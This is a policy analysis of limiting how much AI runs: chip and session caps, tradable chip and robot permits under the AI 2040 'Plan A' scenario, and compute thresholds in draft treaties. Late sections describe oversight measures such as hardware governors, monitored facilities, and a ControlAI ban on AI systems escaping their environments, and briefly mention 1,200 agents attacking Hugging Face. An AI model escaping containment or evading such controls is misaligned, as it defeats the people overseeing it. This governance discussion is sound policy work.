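Cutting the number of loaded copies might achieve almost nothing. If the model takes up 400 gigabytes, two groups of eight H100s that each hold a copy have a total of 480 gigabytes left for users' conversations. Sixteen chips sharing a single copy have 880 gigabytes left, because they store the weights only once. The chips would have to exchange more data, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that little public data exists on how output per chip changes in large clusters. Still, the company could probably keep serving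 most of its 2 million sessions.

A cap on sessions leaves all 100,000 chips in use, so the company would look for ways to get more from each session, such as making sessions faster. A session that produced 100 tokens per second could alternate between two customers, since people read and type much more slowly. The gain would be less than double, because chips are most efficient when they serve many sessions at once. The company could instead switch to a larger model or have each session try a problem several times. Similarly, when arms treaties limited the number of missile launchers, states put several warheads on each missile.

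A regulator could try to prevent this by giving more capable sessions more weight. Shiller uses a formula of this kind to compare AI systems as possible objects of moral concern. Each system receives 1 to 3 points for each of five traits, such as general intelligence and the ability to learn, and its weight is the total squared, divided by 225. A system with the maximum of 15 points counts nine times as much as one with the minimum of 5. A regulator would choose different traits, but companies would have strong reasons to dispute the scores, because under this formula moving from 10 points to 11 would use up 21% more of a company's quota.

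A limit on tokens is harder to evade by running sessions faster, but it gives the company a reason to get more work out of each token. The company could use the chips left idle to run a larger model that needs more computation per token and solves problems in fewer tokens. A cut in chips or FLOP/s leaves the company no spare computing power. It can still choose between many slow sessions and fewer fast ones, but it can increase the total output only by using its hardware more efficiently.

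### How quickly a chip cap would loosen

Engineers can get more output from the same chips in several ways. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning, which removes parts of the network that contribute little. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together instead of producing them one at a time. Developers can also train a smaller model that matches an older, larger one.

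The estimates that Barnett cites, of threefold to sixtyfold yearly savings in training computation, give some idea of the pace, but they are an uncertain guide to the computation needed to run models. A smaller model of equal ability uses less computation for every answer. Better training data may reduce the computation needed for training without changing the amount needed for each answer, while quantization can reduce the resources needed to run a finished model, however much computation its training took.

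Suppose the government halves the company's chips to 50,000, which at first halves its sessions to 1 million. If the computation needed per session then falls by half each year, the company is back to 2 million sessions after twelve months. At a threefold improvement per year it recovers in less than eight months, and at sixtyfold in about two. After three years, the 50,000 chips could serve 8 million sessions of the original quality at the twofold rate, or 27 million at the threefold rate.

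The cap itself might change how fast software improves, because developers would have fewer chips for experiments but much more reason to economise on computing power. They might also use the computing power they save to improve answers, in which case the number of sessions would grow more slowly while each one became more capable.

If demand for AI levelled off, a fixed chip cap could eventually stop having any effect, because software gains could let the permitted chips run every session that anyone wanted. Shiller expects that hundreds of millions of the AI systems in that forecast could exist by the early 2030s, with their number limited more by people's interest and comfort than by computing power.

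### Lowering the cap on a schedule

Governments could respond by lowering the cap each year. To hold the company at 1 million sessions while efficiency tripled annually, they would cut its chips from 50,000 to about 16,700 after one year, 5,600 after two and 1,900 after three. In the first year alone, the company would have to stop using about 33,000 chips for AI. At $40,000 each, those chips would have cost $1.3 billion. A buyer who planned to use its chips for five years would have to expect most of them to stand idle long before then. The idle chips would also make it easier for a country to expand rapidly if it later left the agreement.

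The schedule would also have to predict technical progress. If the government assumed a threefold improvement each year and the true rate was fivefold, the company would have about 4.6 million sessions after three years instead of 1 million. If the true rate was twofold, the company would have about 300,000, and many customers would have lost a service that the cap was not meant to restrict.

A regulator could avoid some of this guesswork by measuring efficiency each year. Testers might run the same set of tasks on a standard block of chips with the best available software, and the regulator would adjust the cap based on the result. But the best software may be secret, and a company that revealed an improvement would have its quota cut. Testers who relied on public software would underestimate progress, and the cap would be too loose.

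When several governments share a cap, the default if they can't agree on the next figure matters a lot. If the old number stays in force, any government that wants more AI can get it by delaying the talks while software improves. If the cap falls automatically, a government that thinks the cut is too deep has to persuade the others to change it before its hospitals and banks lose capacity.

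## How would tradable permits for chips and robots work?

*AI 2040*, the scenario that recommends a deal between the United States and China, includes a permit system for AI hardware. Under its main proposal, Plan A, the number of chips and robots could grow at most fourfold each year. Owners would have to buy permits for them, and most of the money would go to the public.

AI Futures Project recommends Plan A and tries to predict what would happen if governments adopted it, but doesn't predict that they will. The group puts the chance that they adopt Plan A or something similar at only 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group. The prices and growth rates below are the group's own projections, which can't be checked against real data because no market in robot permits exists.

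### Fourfold growth

In the scenario, the two governments reach their deal in 2029, and other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain eventually join. AI improves gradually until the mid-2030s, when it matches top human experts in nearly every profession. Companies then stop improving its capabilities but keep increasing the number of AIs. Kokotajlo compares the AIs to a population that doubles once or twice a year, as fast as factories can produce chips and robots.

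Kokotajlo disagreed when the interviewer suggested that companies could keep making copies as fast as they wanted. In the scenario, growth becomes so rapid that governments fear it will be destabilising and restrict it. The scenario therefore combines a limit on capability with a separate cap on deployment, though Kokotajlo says the cap is not one of Plan A's core principles.

The governments in the deal confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, which they monitor much as they monitor data centres. They also allow total robot and chip production to grow by at most a factor of four per year. In 2032 the United States is capped at 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Companies want far more, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

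Eighty million robots would be about one for every four Americans. Five billion H100-equivalents is more than a thousand times the world's total at the end of 2024, which was roughly 4 million by Milkweed's estimate. At $40,000 each, they would cost $200 trillion, so the scenario depends on computing power becoming much cheaper. If each ran 20 instances, as in the earlier illustration, all five billion could run 100 billion instances.

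Permits would also eventually stop being scarce if the cap quadrupled each year. From 80 million robots in 2032, the US limit would rise to 320 million in 2033, 5 billion in 2035 and 5 trillion in 2040. Well before 2040, a shortage of metal, energy or buyers would limit the number of robots more than the permits would. The chip cap would loosen even faster, since a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency would let the number of AI instances grow twelvefold each year.

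Some summaries of the plan seem to describe a tighter limit. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) write that countries cap growth at one doubling per year, whereas the plan lets the number of chips and robots increase fourfold, which is two doublings. The single doubling refers to the economy, which the authors expect to double about once a year as a result.

Output grows more slowly than the number of machines because it also depends on things that can't quadruple in a year, such as land, mines and people. In a standard simple model that holds everything else fixed, quadrupling the machines multiplies output by 4^*s*, where *s* is the machines' share in production, so output doubles if *s* is one half. The growth of about 85% that 80,000 Hours gives for 2032–33 would correspond to a share of 0.44. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* gives 50% for 2032, which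 would fit a share of about 0.3, a lower figure, as one might expect while robots are still spreading. This is only a rough check on these figures, but it shows that a fourfold limit on machines is compatible with one doubling of the economy.

The limit could also apply to a different quantity. In *Plan A*, a list of open questions, Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, suggests that someone write a similar scenario about "GPU arms control", in which countries limit either their stock of AI chips or the flow of new ones. A limit on the stock would set how many chips a country may have, and the country could replace those that wear out. A limit on the flow would set how many it may add each year, so a country that started with more would keep its lead for longer.

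Larsen is also interested in a version of Plan A that would slow AI mainly by limiting computing power rather than research on algorithms. Larsen thinks this would be easier to enforce and would leave fewer chips for a race if the deal collapsed. The group's best guess is that cutting the computing power for research to a tenth would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. Fourfold annual growth in computing power would have the opposite effect, so Plan A needs separate rules to keep the new chips out of capabilities research.

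### How a permit gets its price

A permit has a price only if there are fewer permits than people want. Suppose six factory owners each want one more robot. After paying for the robot and its electricity, they expect to earn $400,000, $300,000, $250,000, $200,000, $120,000 and $40,000 from it over its working life. Without a cap, all six would buy one.

Now suppose the government auctions a limited number of permits and charges every winner the lowest winning bid:

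| Permits issued | Price per permit | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| 4 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 5 | $120,000 | $600,000 |
| 6 | $40,000 | $240,000 |

With four permits, each costs $200,000. The robots cost no more to build than before, and their owners pay for the permits out of profit they would otherwise have kept. No one would buy a seventh permit, and the price would fall to zero.

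At $200,000 each, one million permits would raise $200 billion. If the United States went from 20 million robots to 80 million in one year, and each new robot needed a lifetime permit, the government would sell 60 million permits for $12 trillion. If owners instead had to renew all 80 million permits every year at that price, the government would collect $16 trillion a year from robots alone.

According to a largely favourable review of the plan, $200,000 is too low given the plan's forecasts of robot productivity. A robot working around the clock would work about 8,760 hours a year. If that work would otherwise cost $20 an hour, it would be worth about $175,000 a year, and a lifetime permit bought for $200,000 would pay for itself in little more than a year, leaving aside the cost of the robot. Buyers would then bid well above $200,000. But as robots spread, they would lower the price of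 the work they do, which would also lower the value of a permit.

The price could also be far lower. Windfall Trust reports that critics dispute the scenario's assumptions about how quickly AI spreads through the economy and how much automated research speeds up progress. If companies took ten years to reorganise around robots, the United States might want only 30 million robots in 2032. The cap of 80 million would then have no effect, and permits would be almost worthless.

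*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* is the scenario authors' reply to one of these critics, who thinks the plan gets much of the economics wrong and assumes that AI will spread extremely fast. It calls Plan A "extremely iterative", because slower progress and published research would give governments time to gather evidence and respond to it. This is a reasonable defence of the plan as a whole, and governments could presumably change a badly set cap, but it gives no reason to trust the price of $200,000.

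### The citizens' dividend

The US government would pay out most of the fees from chip and robot permits to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend". Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that the dividend starts at $45,000 per person in 2032 and rises to $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Larsen and co-author Romeo Dean discussed the plan on the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, according to which these are yearly payments. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, so the dividend largely replaces wages for most people.

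The first figure is roughly consistent with the permit price. Giving $45,000 to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would take about $12 trillion, the amount that selling 60 million robot permits would raise. Chip permits would bring in more, and the government would keep part of the total.

The later figures require permit fees to take a much larger share of the economy. At 85% growth a year, output would rise about sixfold between 2032 and 2035, while the dividend rises twenty-two-fold. If the cap quadrupled each year, the number of permits would rise sixty-four-fold, so permit fees could still pay for the dividend even if the average price fell by about two-thirds. The $1 million payment therefore depends on companies still being willing to pay tens of thousands of dollars for a robot permit when the country already has billions of robots.

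Paying people out of permit fees also gives them a financial interest in the size of the cap. In the auction above, the government earns the most by selling four permits and less by selling three or five. If safety required a cap of three, the dividend would fall slightly, and voters who lived on it might object. They might also oppose a larger cap that would make goods cheaper. Governments could weaken this link by fixing the dividend in advance and covering any shortfall from other taxes, but in a country where hardly anyone works, those taxes would also have to come mostly from AI.

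In the scenario, the US government also pays about 4 billion adults in other countries an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. China is left out because it has a similar boom of its own. An American adult would get nearly 40 times as much at first and 100 times as much by 2035. According to the scenario's appendix, which a commenter on *job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of agi* points to, the foreign payments are smaller only because this seemed more plausible. The difference is therefore a guess about what American voters would accept, and it isn't defended as fair.

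### Why robots as well as chips?

AI without robots can do only desk jobs. Kokotajlo argues that once robots can do physical work too, the artificial population can take over most of the economy, which then starts to grow about as fast as that population. Robots can build power stations, chip factories and more robots. A chip cap would slow this process only if chips were the scarce part, but the 2032 caps allow more than 60 H100-equivalents for every robot. Governments that want to limit how quickly machines take over physical work probably have to count the robots themselves.

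The robot cap also has a security purpose. If the deal collapsed and each side destroyed the other's chips, a country with a large robot workforce could rebuild its chip factories quickly (a later section covers collapse). This danger is small when the deal begins and grows with the number of robots, so it doesn't require a robot cap from the first day.

Defining a robot would be harder than defining a chip. A government would have to decide whether the word covers self-driving cars, delivery drones and the welding arms in car factories. A flat fee of $200,000 per robot would add little to the cost of a large construction machine but would price a small cleaning robot out of the market. Manufacturers would respond by building bigger and faster robots, or by putting six arms on one body. Regulators could charge by weight, power or number of arms, but each measure would favour some manufacturers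 over others.

The zones would help with counting, because inspectors could watch the gates. But they suit factories better than other uses of robots. Kokotajlo imagines robots building new apartment blocks for everyone, and those robots would have to work where people live.

It is also hard to decide which chips to cover, because laptops, phones and games consoles contain processors that could do some of the work of AI chips. Plan A exempts these at first. Astral Codex Ten explains that if production of consumer hardware heads towards about twice its current level, governments might bring consumer chips into cap-and-trade or have manufacturers redesign them so that they can't train AI. They could also do both, requiring permits for ordinary chips but setting no limit on redesigned ones.

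The favourable reviewer expects the robot cap to slow economic growth considerably. Kokotajlo accepts limits on growth but told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." If one purpose of the cap is to soften the loss of jobs, the reviewer thinks 2032 may be too late, because a large shock to employment is likely in about 2031 if governments do nothing. The reviewer also foresees a party dispute in the United States, with Democrats wanting a low cap to protect jobs and Republicans wanting a high one to create wealth.

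### Dividing the permits among countries

A limit on total growth doesn't determine who may own the chips and robots. Several obvious rules could be used to divide them, and each favours different countries. The following example uses invented figures for existing stocks and assumes that only the United States, China and India take part, dividing 100 units of each kind of permit.

| Rule | United States | China | India |
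|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, by existing stock | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Robots, by existing stock | 15 | 80 | 5 |
| Either, by population | 11 | 44 | 45 |

Allocating permits by existing stocks would favor the United States on chips and China on robots. It is the easiest rule to start with, because nobody has to switch anything off. But it also rewards whoever builds most before the agreement takes effect, so each side would have a reason to prolong the talks and build as fast as it could. Negotiators could base the count on an earlier date, but they would then have to agree on how many chips and robots each country had on that date.

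A uniform growth limit has the same effect as allocating permits in proportion to existing stocks, even if the agreement never mentions those stocks. If every country may quadruple its chips each year, a country with 10,000 can go to 40,000, while one with 10 million can go to 40 million. The ratio between their limits stays the same, and a country with no chips gets no allowance. Countries with few chips would need an extra allowance to catch up, which would either reduce other countries' shares or raise the total.

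Dividing permits by population would give a country like India a much larger share. The United States would lose most of its chips, since China has about four times as many people. But China's lead over the United States in robots would shrink from more than five to one in the example to four to one, so a US government might prefer this rule for robots and reject it for chips.

Trade would soften the effects of either rule. If India couldn't use all its permits, it could sell the rest. At the scenario's price of $200,000 each, selling five million robot permits would raise $1 trillion, about a quarter of India's current annual output. But the buyers would probably be companies in the United States and China, whose governments might not let them pay so much to foreign treasuries. Each government might also forbid its companies to sell permits to its main rival, whatever the price.

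With an international auction, governments would not have to agree on a formula for allocating permits. Companies would bid, and permits would go where they earned the most. At first this would mostly be in rich countries with cheap electricity and good factories, while countries with few chips would benefit only through their share of the proceeds. Governments would therefore argue over how to divide the money instead of the permits. A government could also subsidise its companies' bids to gain military or industrial strength, and permits would then go to the companies with the most money behind their bids rather than the most efficient ones.

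The remaining option is for governments to bargain over numbers. According to the favourable review, this bargaining has no Schelling point, meaning an outcome so natural that both sides would expect to settle on it. The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, and any solution to be a complicated set of compromises. Because the security reasons for the cap strengthen slowly, the reviewer suggests leaving it out of the main deal and negotiating it a year or two later. The reviewer also reads one of the scenario's supplements as anticipating this delay.

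Postponing the robot cap would keep a dispute about factory machines from holding up limits on AI chips. But it would also remove a possible bargain. If the United States is ahead in chips and China in robots, each could accept a smaller share where it leads in return for a larger one where it is behind. Once the chip limits were in force, the United States would have less to offer in exchange for a limit on Chinese robots, and China would have had two more years to build them. A sensible compromise might be to agree at the start on a date for the robot talks and a provisional limit on growth in robot numbers.

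*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, raises another objection to bargaining. An agreement is supposed to narrow what the parties can fight over later, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system does. If Plan A's terms depend on what the United States and China can extract from each other, other countries have little reason to sign. With a formula based on population or existing stocks, a small country would at least know what it would have next year.

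### Free allowances for efficient companies

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a permit system with quite different aims, which are to cut the energy that AI uses and to help universities and small companies that can't afford huge data centres. Their system covers inference but not training, the reverse of Barnett's plan, because they think limiting all computation would damage research.

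Bornstein and Bedi propose that an authority give companies above a certain size yearly allowances for the electrical power they use to run their models. A company could sell the allowances it didn't need or save them for later years, and it would face a heavy penalty if it used more power than its allowances covered. The allowances would be free, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that charging for them would lead to "AI leakage", in which companies move to countries without such a system.

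They calculate each company's allowances as follows:

*allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor*

Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company would need per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1. The authority could raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before or abused a monopoly.

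Suppose a large company performs 1,000 units of computation and uses 1.2 units of power for each, while a small one performs 100 and uses 0.8 for each. With a benchmark of 1, the large company receives 1,000 allowances and the small one receives 100. The small company needs only 80 and can sell 20. The large company needs 1,200, so even after buying those 20 it must either become more efficient or cut its computation to 850 units.

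This puts pressure on inefficient companies, but it doesn't firmly limit the total amount of AI. Because allowances depend on output, a company that doubles its computation would eventually receive twice as many. The total is fixed only if the authority also sets an overall maximum and scales everyone's allowances down to fit it. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies improve, reducing the total number of operations. But under their formula, if the benchmark and a company's power use per operation both fall by half, the company can perform as many operations as before with half the energy.

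They also give a mathematical argument that trading reduces computation. A company performs *x* operations at a cost of *a* each, and its error falls as *x* rises, in proportion to 1/*x^k*. It does best by choosing

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).

If allowances trade at a price *b* per operation, the best choice becomes

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)),

which is always smaller. Even a free allowance has a cost to a company that uses it, because the company gives up the chance to sell it. With *k* = 1 and an allowance price three times the running cost, the company would halve its computation.

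The number of free allowances doesn't appear in either formula, so a company that received twice as many would be richer but would run the same amount of AI. Similarly, if permits could move freely between countries, the initial division would decide who received the money and have much less effect on where the robots worked. Governments are unlikely to allow completely free trade in something with military uses, which is one reason they would fight so hard over the division.

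The model covers a single year and takes the allowance price as given, so it leaves out the effect of tying allowances to output. If a company expects that running more AI this year will earn it more free allowances next year, it has a reason to run more. This could cancel part of the reduction that the formula predicts.

Bornstein and Bedi cite China as evidence that scarcity improves efficiency. US export rules kept the best chips from Chinese developers, and one of them, DeepSeek, matched leading models at a fraction of their training and running costs. This one case doesn't show how much the restrictions contributed, since every developer benefits from cheaper computation. To the extent that scarcity does improve efficiency, it helps Bornstein and Bedi's scheme but weakens Plan A's chip cap.

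A tax would avoid the problem of distributing permits. The alternatives that Bornstein and Bedi review include taxes on data centres' electricity, on operations, and on the tokens that companies sell. A tax fixes the price and leaves the quantity to the market, so a government could not be sure how many systems would run. With permits, the government would set the quantity but could not be sure of the price. A government that mainly wanted revenue or cleaner data centres might well choose a tax, but one that had promised a rival to stay below a certain number of chips would need to limit the quantity.

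### Would permits entrench large firms?

A start-up that wanted 1,000 robots would need $200 million for permits before it had built any. A large company could pay this from its profits or borrow against its other assets, and it could spread the cost of lawyers and record-keeping over more business. Bornstein and Bedi cite research that puts a company's annual cost of complying with the EU's AI Act at up to nearly $35,000, excluding certification. That is trivial for a large developer but a burden for a company with three employees.

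If governments gave free permits to the owners of existing chips and robots, those owners would have an even larger advantage over new competitors. A company with a million robots would receive permits worth $200 billion, while new competitors would pay full price for theirs. An auction would treat companies more equally because they would all pay the same price for a permit, and the public would receive the money.

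Selling spare allowances might give small companies a new source of income, as Bornstein and Bedi hope, but a company that sells its allowances can't also use them to grow. A new company would also have no past output on which to base its allocation, so the authority would need to set aside some allowances for new companies or let them estimate their first year's use. It could also exempt small companies, as Bornstein and Bedi do by covering only those above a certain amount of computation. But under a cap on quantity, a large owner could use the exemption to escape the cap by dividing its operations among many small companies.

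Plan A protects competition mainly by requiring companies to publish their AI research. According to Plan A, secret algorithms are the main advantage leading companies have today, so dozens of companies around the world should catch up once the research is public. But if everyone has the same algorithms, the right to run chips and robots matters more, and a company that held most of the permits could keep its rivals small even if their models were just as good.

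Such a company might buy permits it didn't need. In the auction with four permits, suppose the owner who expects to earn $400,000 from a robot would lose $300,000 in other business if a particular competitor got one too. That owner would pay up to $300,000 for a second permit and leave it unused. The auction would still raise plenty of money, and the number of robots would stay below the cap, so the treasury and foreign inspectors would have little reason to object.

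Governments could limit the share of permits that any company may hold, or cancel permits that go unused for several months. They could also lease permits for a year at a time, so that a start-up with 1,000 robots wouldn't have to buy permits upfront to cover the robots' whole working lives. Short leases would also make it easier to lower the cap. But owners would have to build factories without knowing whether they could afford the permits to run robots in them two years later.

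## How do draft treaties limit the computing power that runs AI?

Plan A's permits would limit the total number of chips and robots. Draft treaties on advanced AI mostly limit the computation used to train a model. Two of the drafts discussed here also limit how fast a single AI system may run, but none limits how many systems may run in total.

Draft treaties commonly focus on training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and then proposed its own treaty, which also starts from a threshold for developing models.

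### Thresholds in four proposals

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare give numerical thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from advancing towards systems substantially smarter than people. Barnett's plan builds on this draft, which Barnett helped to write. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent such systems for at least 20 years. The fourth is Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

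Anything above a threshold in the table is either prohibited or subject to licensing or monitoring. The last column shows what each threshold applies to.

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | Training |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 FLOP of post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Training |
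| Scher and colleagues | None given | 16 H100-equivalents | Size of an unmonitored cluster |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Training |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s | Speed of one system or data centre |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Training |
| Aguirre | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s | Speed of one system |

Post-training is further training of a model after its main training run. Aguirre's proposal caps computing speed at 100,000 H100-equivalents and requires a licence starting at 1,000. *A Narrow Path* sets the cap at 10,000 and starts licensing at 100. None of the limits in the table applies to total deployment.

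Miotti has worked on two drafts with different limits. *A Narrow Path* sets a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set much lower thresholds for training and no limit on speed. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from ControlAI, the campaign group behind *A Narrow Path*, gives the same licensing thresholds as that plan, 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s, but no ceiling on speed.

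### What a speed ceiling does

Aguirre's ceiling applies to a series of outputs from one system. To find the system's speed, a regulator would divide the computation used to produce each output by the time since the previous one. Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the output, including computation by other AI systems that supplied input. The count goes back only to the last point where a person significantly changed that input.

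The boundaries of a system therefore depend on which computations influence one another. The company in the earlier examples has 100,000 chips with a combined speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, which equals the ceiling. But its 2 million sessions serve different customers and don't affect each other, so each counts as a separate system running at about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, one two-millionth of the ceiling. The company could add a million chips and serve 20 million more customers without bringing any of these systems closer to the ceiling.

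If all 2 million sessions worked on one task and shared results, they would become a single system at the limit. The limit therefore restricts how many agents can work together, but it allows very large groups. The 1,200 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have needed about 60 chips at the same illustrative speeds, less than a thousandth of what Aguirre would permit.

The number of systems at the ceiling could also grow as fast as the supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, these chips could run about 200 systems at the ceiling, or 400 million sessions like those in the example.

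Aguirre's other limit, 10^27 FLOP, also affects running systems because it counts all the computation behind an output, from both training and running the system. Suppose a model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and then ran at the full 10^20 FLOP/s with no significant human input. It would use up the rest of its allowance in 58 days. An ordinary session from the example would take more than 300,000 years to do the same, so this limit would matter only for enormous systems that work on their own for long periods. Those are among the systems Aguirre most wants to prevent.

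Checking all this would be difficult. On a strict reading, an agent that reads web pages written by other companies' AI systems would be part of the same system as them. For a model running at a steady rate, Aguirre suggests using the speed of the cluster it runs on as an approximation. That is easier to measure, but it would count the example company's 2 million unrelated sessions as one system if they shared a cluster.

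Aguirre (2025) suggests, in the chapter *How to not build AGI*, that manufacturers could build the speed limit into the hardware. Each chip would have a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would keep a cluster from growing beyond a certain size. This would limit training more effectively than it would limit agents, because training a large model requires very fast connections between chips, while agents can work together by exchanging short text messages. Agents on two clusters just under the ceiling could cooperate over an ordinary internet connection. Under Aguirre's definition, the two clusters would then form one system above the ceiling, even though each chip was directly connected only to chips on its list.

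Another part of Aguirre's plan comes closer to a cap on the total. Clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. If the governor refused because enough chips were already running, that would be per-unit approval. However, Aguirre sets no total for the governor to enforce, and by default the governor would be the company that sold the chips, which would have little reason to refuse a customer.

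Aguirre acknowledges that unless such limits are quite low, they probably won't prevent AI that could seriously disrupt society. To address that risk, Aguirre relies on licensing and on strict legal liability for the most dangerous systems. Systems at no more than a tenth of both limits could qualify for ordinary liability instead. A company would then have a legal reason to keep each system below 10,000 H100-equivalents, which it could do by running many smaller systems instead of one large one.

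The speed ceiling in *A Narrow Path* is ten times lower than Aguirre's. In ControlAI's brief, the matching licence applies to data centres and cloud providers, so the ceiling probably applies to each data centre. If so, the example company could split its 100,000 chips among ten sites and still serve all 2 million sessions.

The ceiling would have more effect on training. At 10^19 FLOP/s, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years, so a developer confined to one data centre would rarely get near the plan's limit on training. Aguirre's two limits are better matched, because a cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

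### What running systems may do

ControlAI's brief would also prohibit running AI systems from escaping their designated environments or improving other AI systems. A regulator could delete the systems of a developer who broke these rules. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need a further licence, but approval would be automatic if the application didn't significantly increase the model's capabilities. Once licensed, the developer could run any number of copies, as with type approval.

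*A Narrow Path* proposes a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. When the plan appeared, one commenter thought the ban would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The plan's writers replied that the ban covers only AI that developers produce through mathematical optimisation, which leaves most software untouched. Another comment pointed out that this description fits nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT.

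The critics have a point that the rule is broad. It would stop a company from using its chatbot to help write its next chatbot, and Anthropic says its own model already does much of that work. But the rule would not slow the spread of AI in offices, because companies could run any number of AI customer service agents, even a billion, without breaking it.

### Running existing models under the MIRI agreement

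Scher and colleagues want people to keep using current AI. Inspectors would first determine whether a group of chips is running existing models or training new ones. Their agreement would allow running existing models and set no limit on how many copies may run.

Anyone with a concentration of chips above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 or more in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A company could still have a million chips in such facilities if it could obtain them.

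Article VII of a related draft treaty would let the inspecting agency monitor these sites (covered in a later section) and restrict how their chips operate. For example, the agency could limit the speed of the connections between chips, or between the chips and the rest of the data centre. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas eight chips can run a copy of a finished model without communicating with any others. Slow connections between groups of eight would therefore obstruct training but leave most inference unaffected.

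The agency could also limit the chips' computing speed or their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they fetch data from memory. Memory bandwidth often determines how fast a chip generates text, so a moderate limit on computing speed might barely reduce its output. Halving the memory bandwidth could cut output by nearly half, and the example company might then have to drop close to a million of its sessions.

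Finally, the agency could restrict the numerical precision of chips, meaning the number of bits they use for each number. AI models work well with a few bits, while many scientific simulations need more. A chip that could only do high-precision arithmetic would still be useful for forecasting the weather but would run AI much more slowly.

Any of these restrictions could reduce the amount of AI in operation, but Article VII doesn't let the agency impose them simply because it thinks too many AI systems are running. The limits on connections, computing speed and memory are meant to help inspectors distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training, and the limits on precision are meant to help them distinguish AI from other work.

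However, if the agency decides that its methods can't give enough assurance that a group of chips is being used within the rules, the chips must be powered down. Inspectors must then keep checking that they stay off. If inspectors couldn't rule out secret training at the example company, all 2 million sessions might stop.

Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the last resort that makes such a regime reliable. So in practice, how much AI could run would depend on how good the monitoring was. Scher and colleagues hope to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, partly because finer control would let more chips run safe applications.

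### A ban on using larger models

Miotti's 2023 treaty would go further than the other drafts by requiring countries to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. The threshold measures the computation needed to develop a system, but the ban also covers running it.

Miotti's treaty would outlaw models that people already use, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Their own agreement would let both models stay in use in any number of copies. Miotti's treaty would set no limit on copies of models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, but from 10^21 FLOP upwards both developers and users would have to show that they had suitable safeguards.

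The ban on possession would be very hard to enforce. Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss-120B, which take up about 60 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, so the model fits on a single H100. Miotti would have governments report large concentrations of advanced hardware and allow inspections. These measures would help enforce the ban in data centres but would not detect a lone chip in an office.

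The treaty also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, the limit would leave out most of the computation it was meant to cover. Negotiators could easily correct this, but they would need to agree on how to convert between operations of different precision.

### Would any draft limit the total?

None of the thresholds in the table's four proposals would limit the number of instances, nor would Miotti's 2023 treaty for models below 10^24 FLOP. The closest measure to a limit on the total is a cap on chip production, for which the table gives no figure. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, both Al Ramiah and colleagues and Scher and colleagues include such caps.

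If production stopped at 20.2 million chips, the world could run no more than the 400 million sessions estimated above, at least until software improved.

The drafts don't restrict deployment, mainly because their supporters worry more about superintelligence than about the spread of existing AI. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also help with other risks, including mass unemployment caused by AI. A halt could plausibly protect jobs that only future models could do, but companies could still use existing models to replace as many workers as possible.

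### Are 16 chips too few?

One objection to the limit of 16 H100-equivalents is that it is too low. A university department or medium-sized company with no intention of building dangerous AI might own that many chips, and it would have to move them to a monitored facility or give some up.

The argument for such a low limit is that even a small cluster can do a lot of training over time. At full speed, 16 H100s perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. A hundred would reach 10^24 in less than four months, and a thousand in twelve days. If the limit were 100, someone could train a prohibited model in an unmonitored building within a few months. Real clusters are slower, so training would take longer, but raising the limit even to 100 would still weaken the ban.

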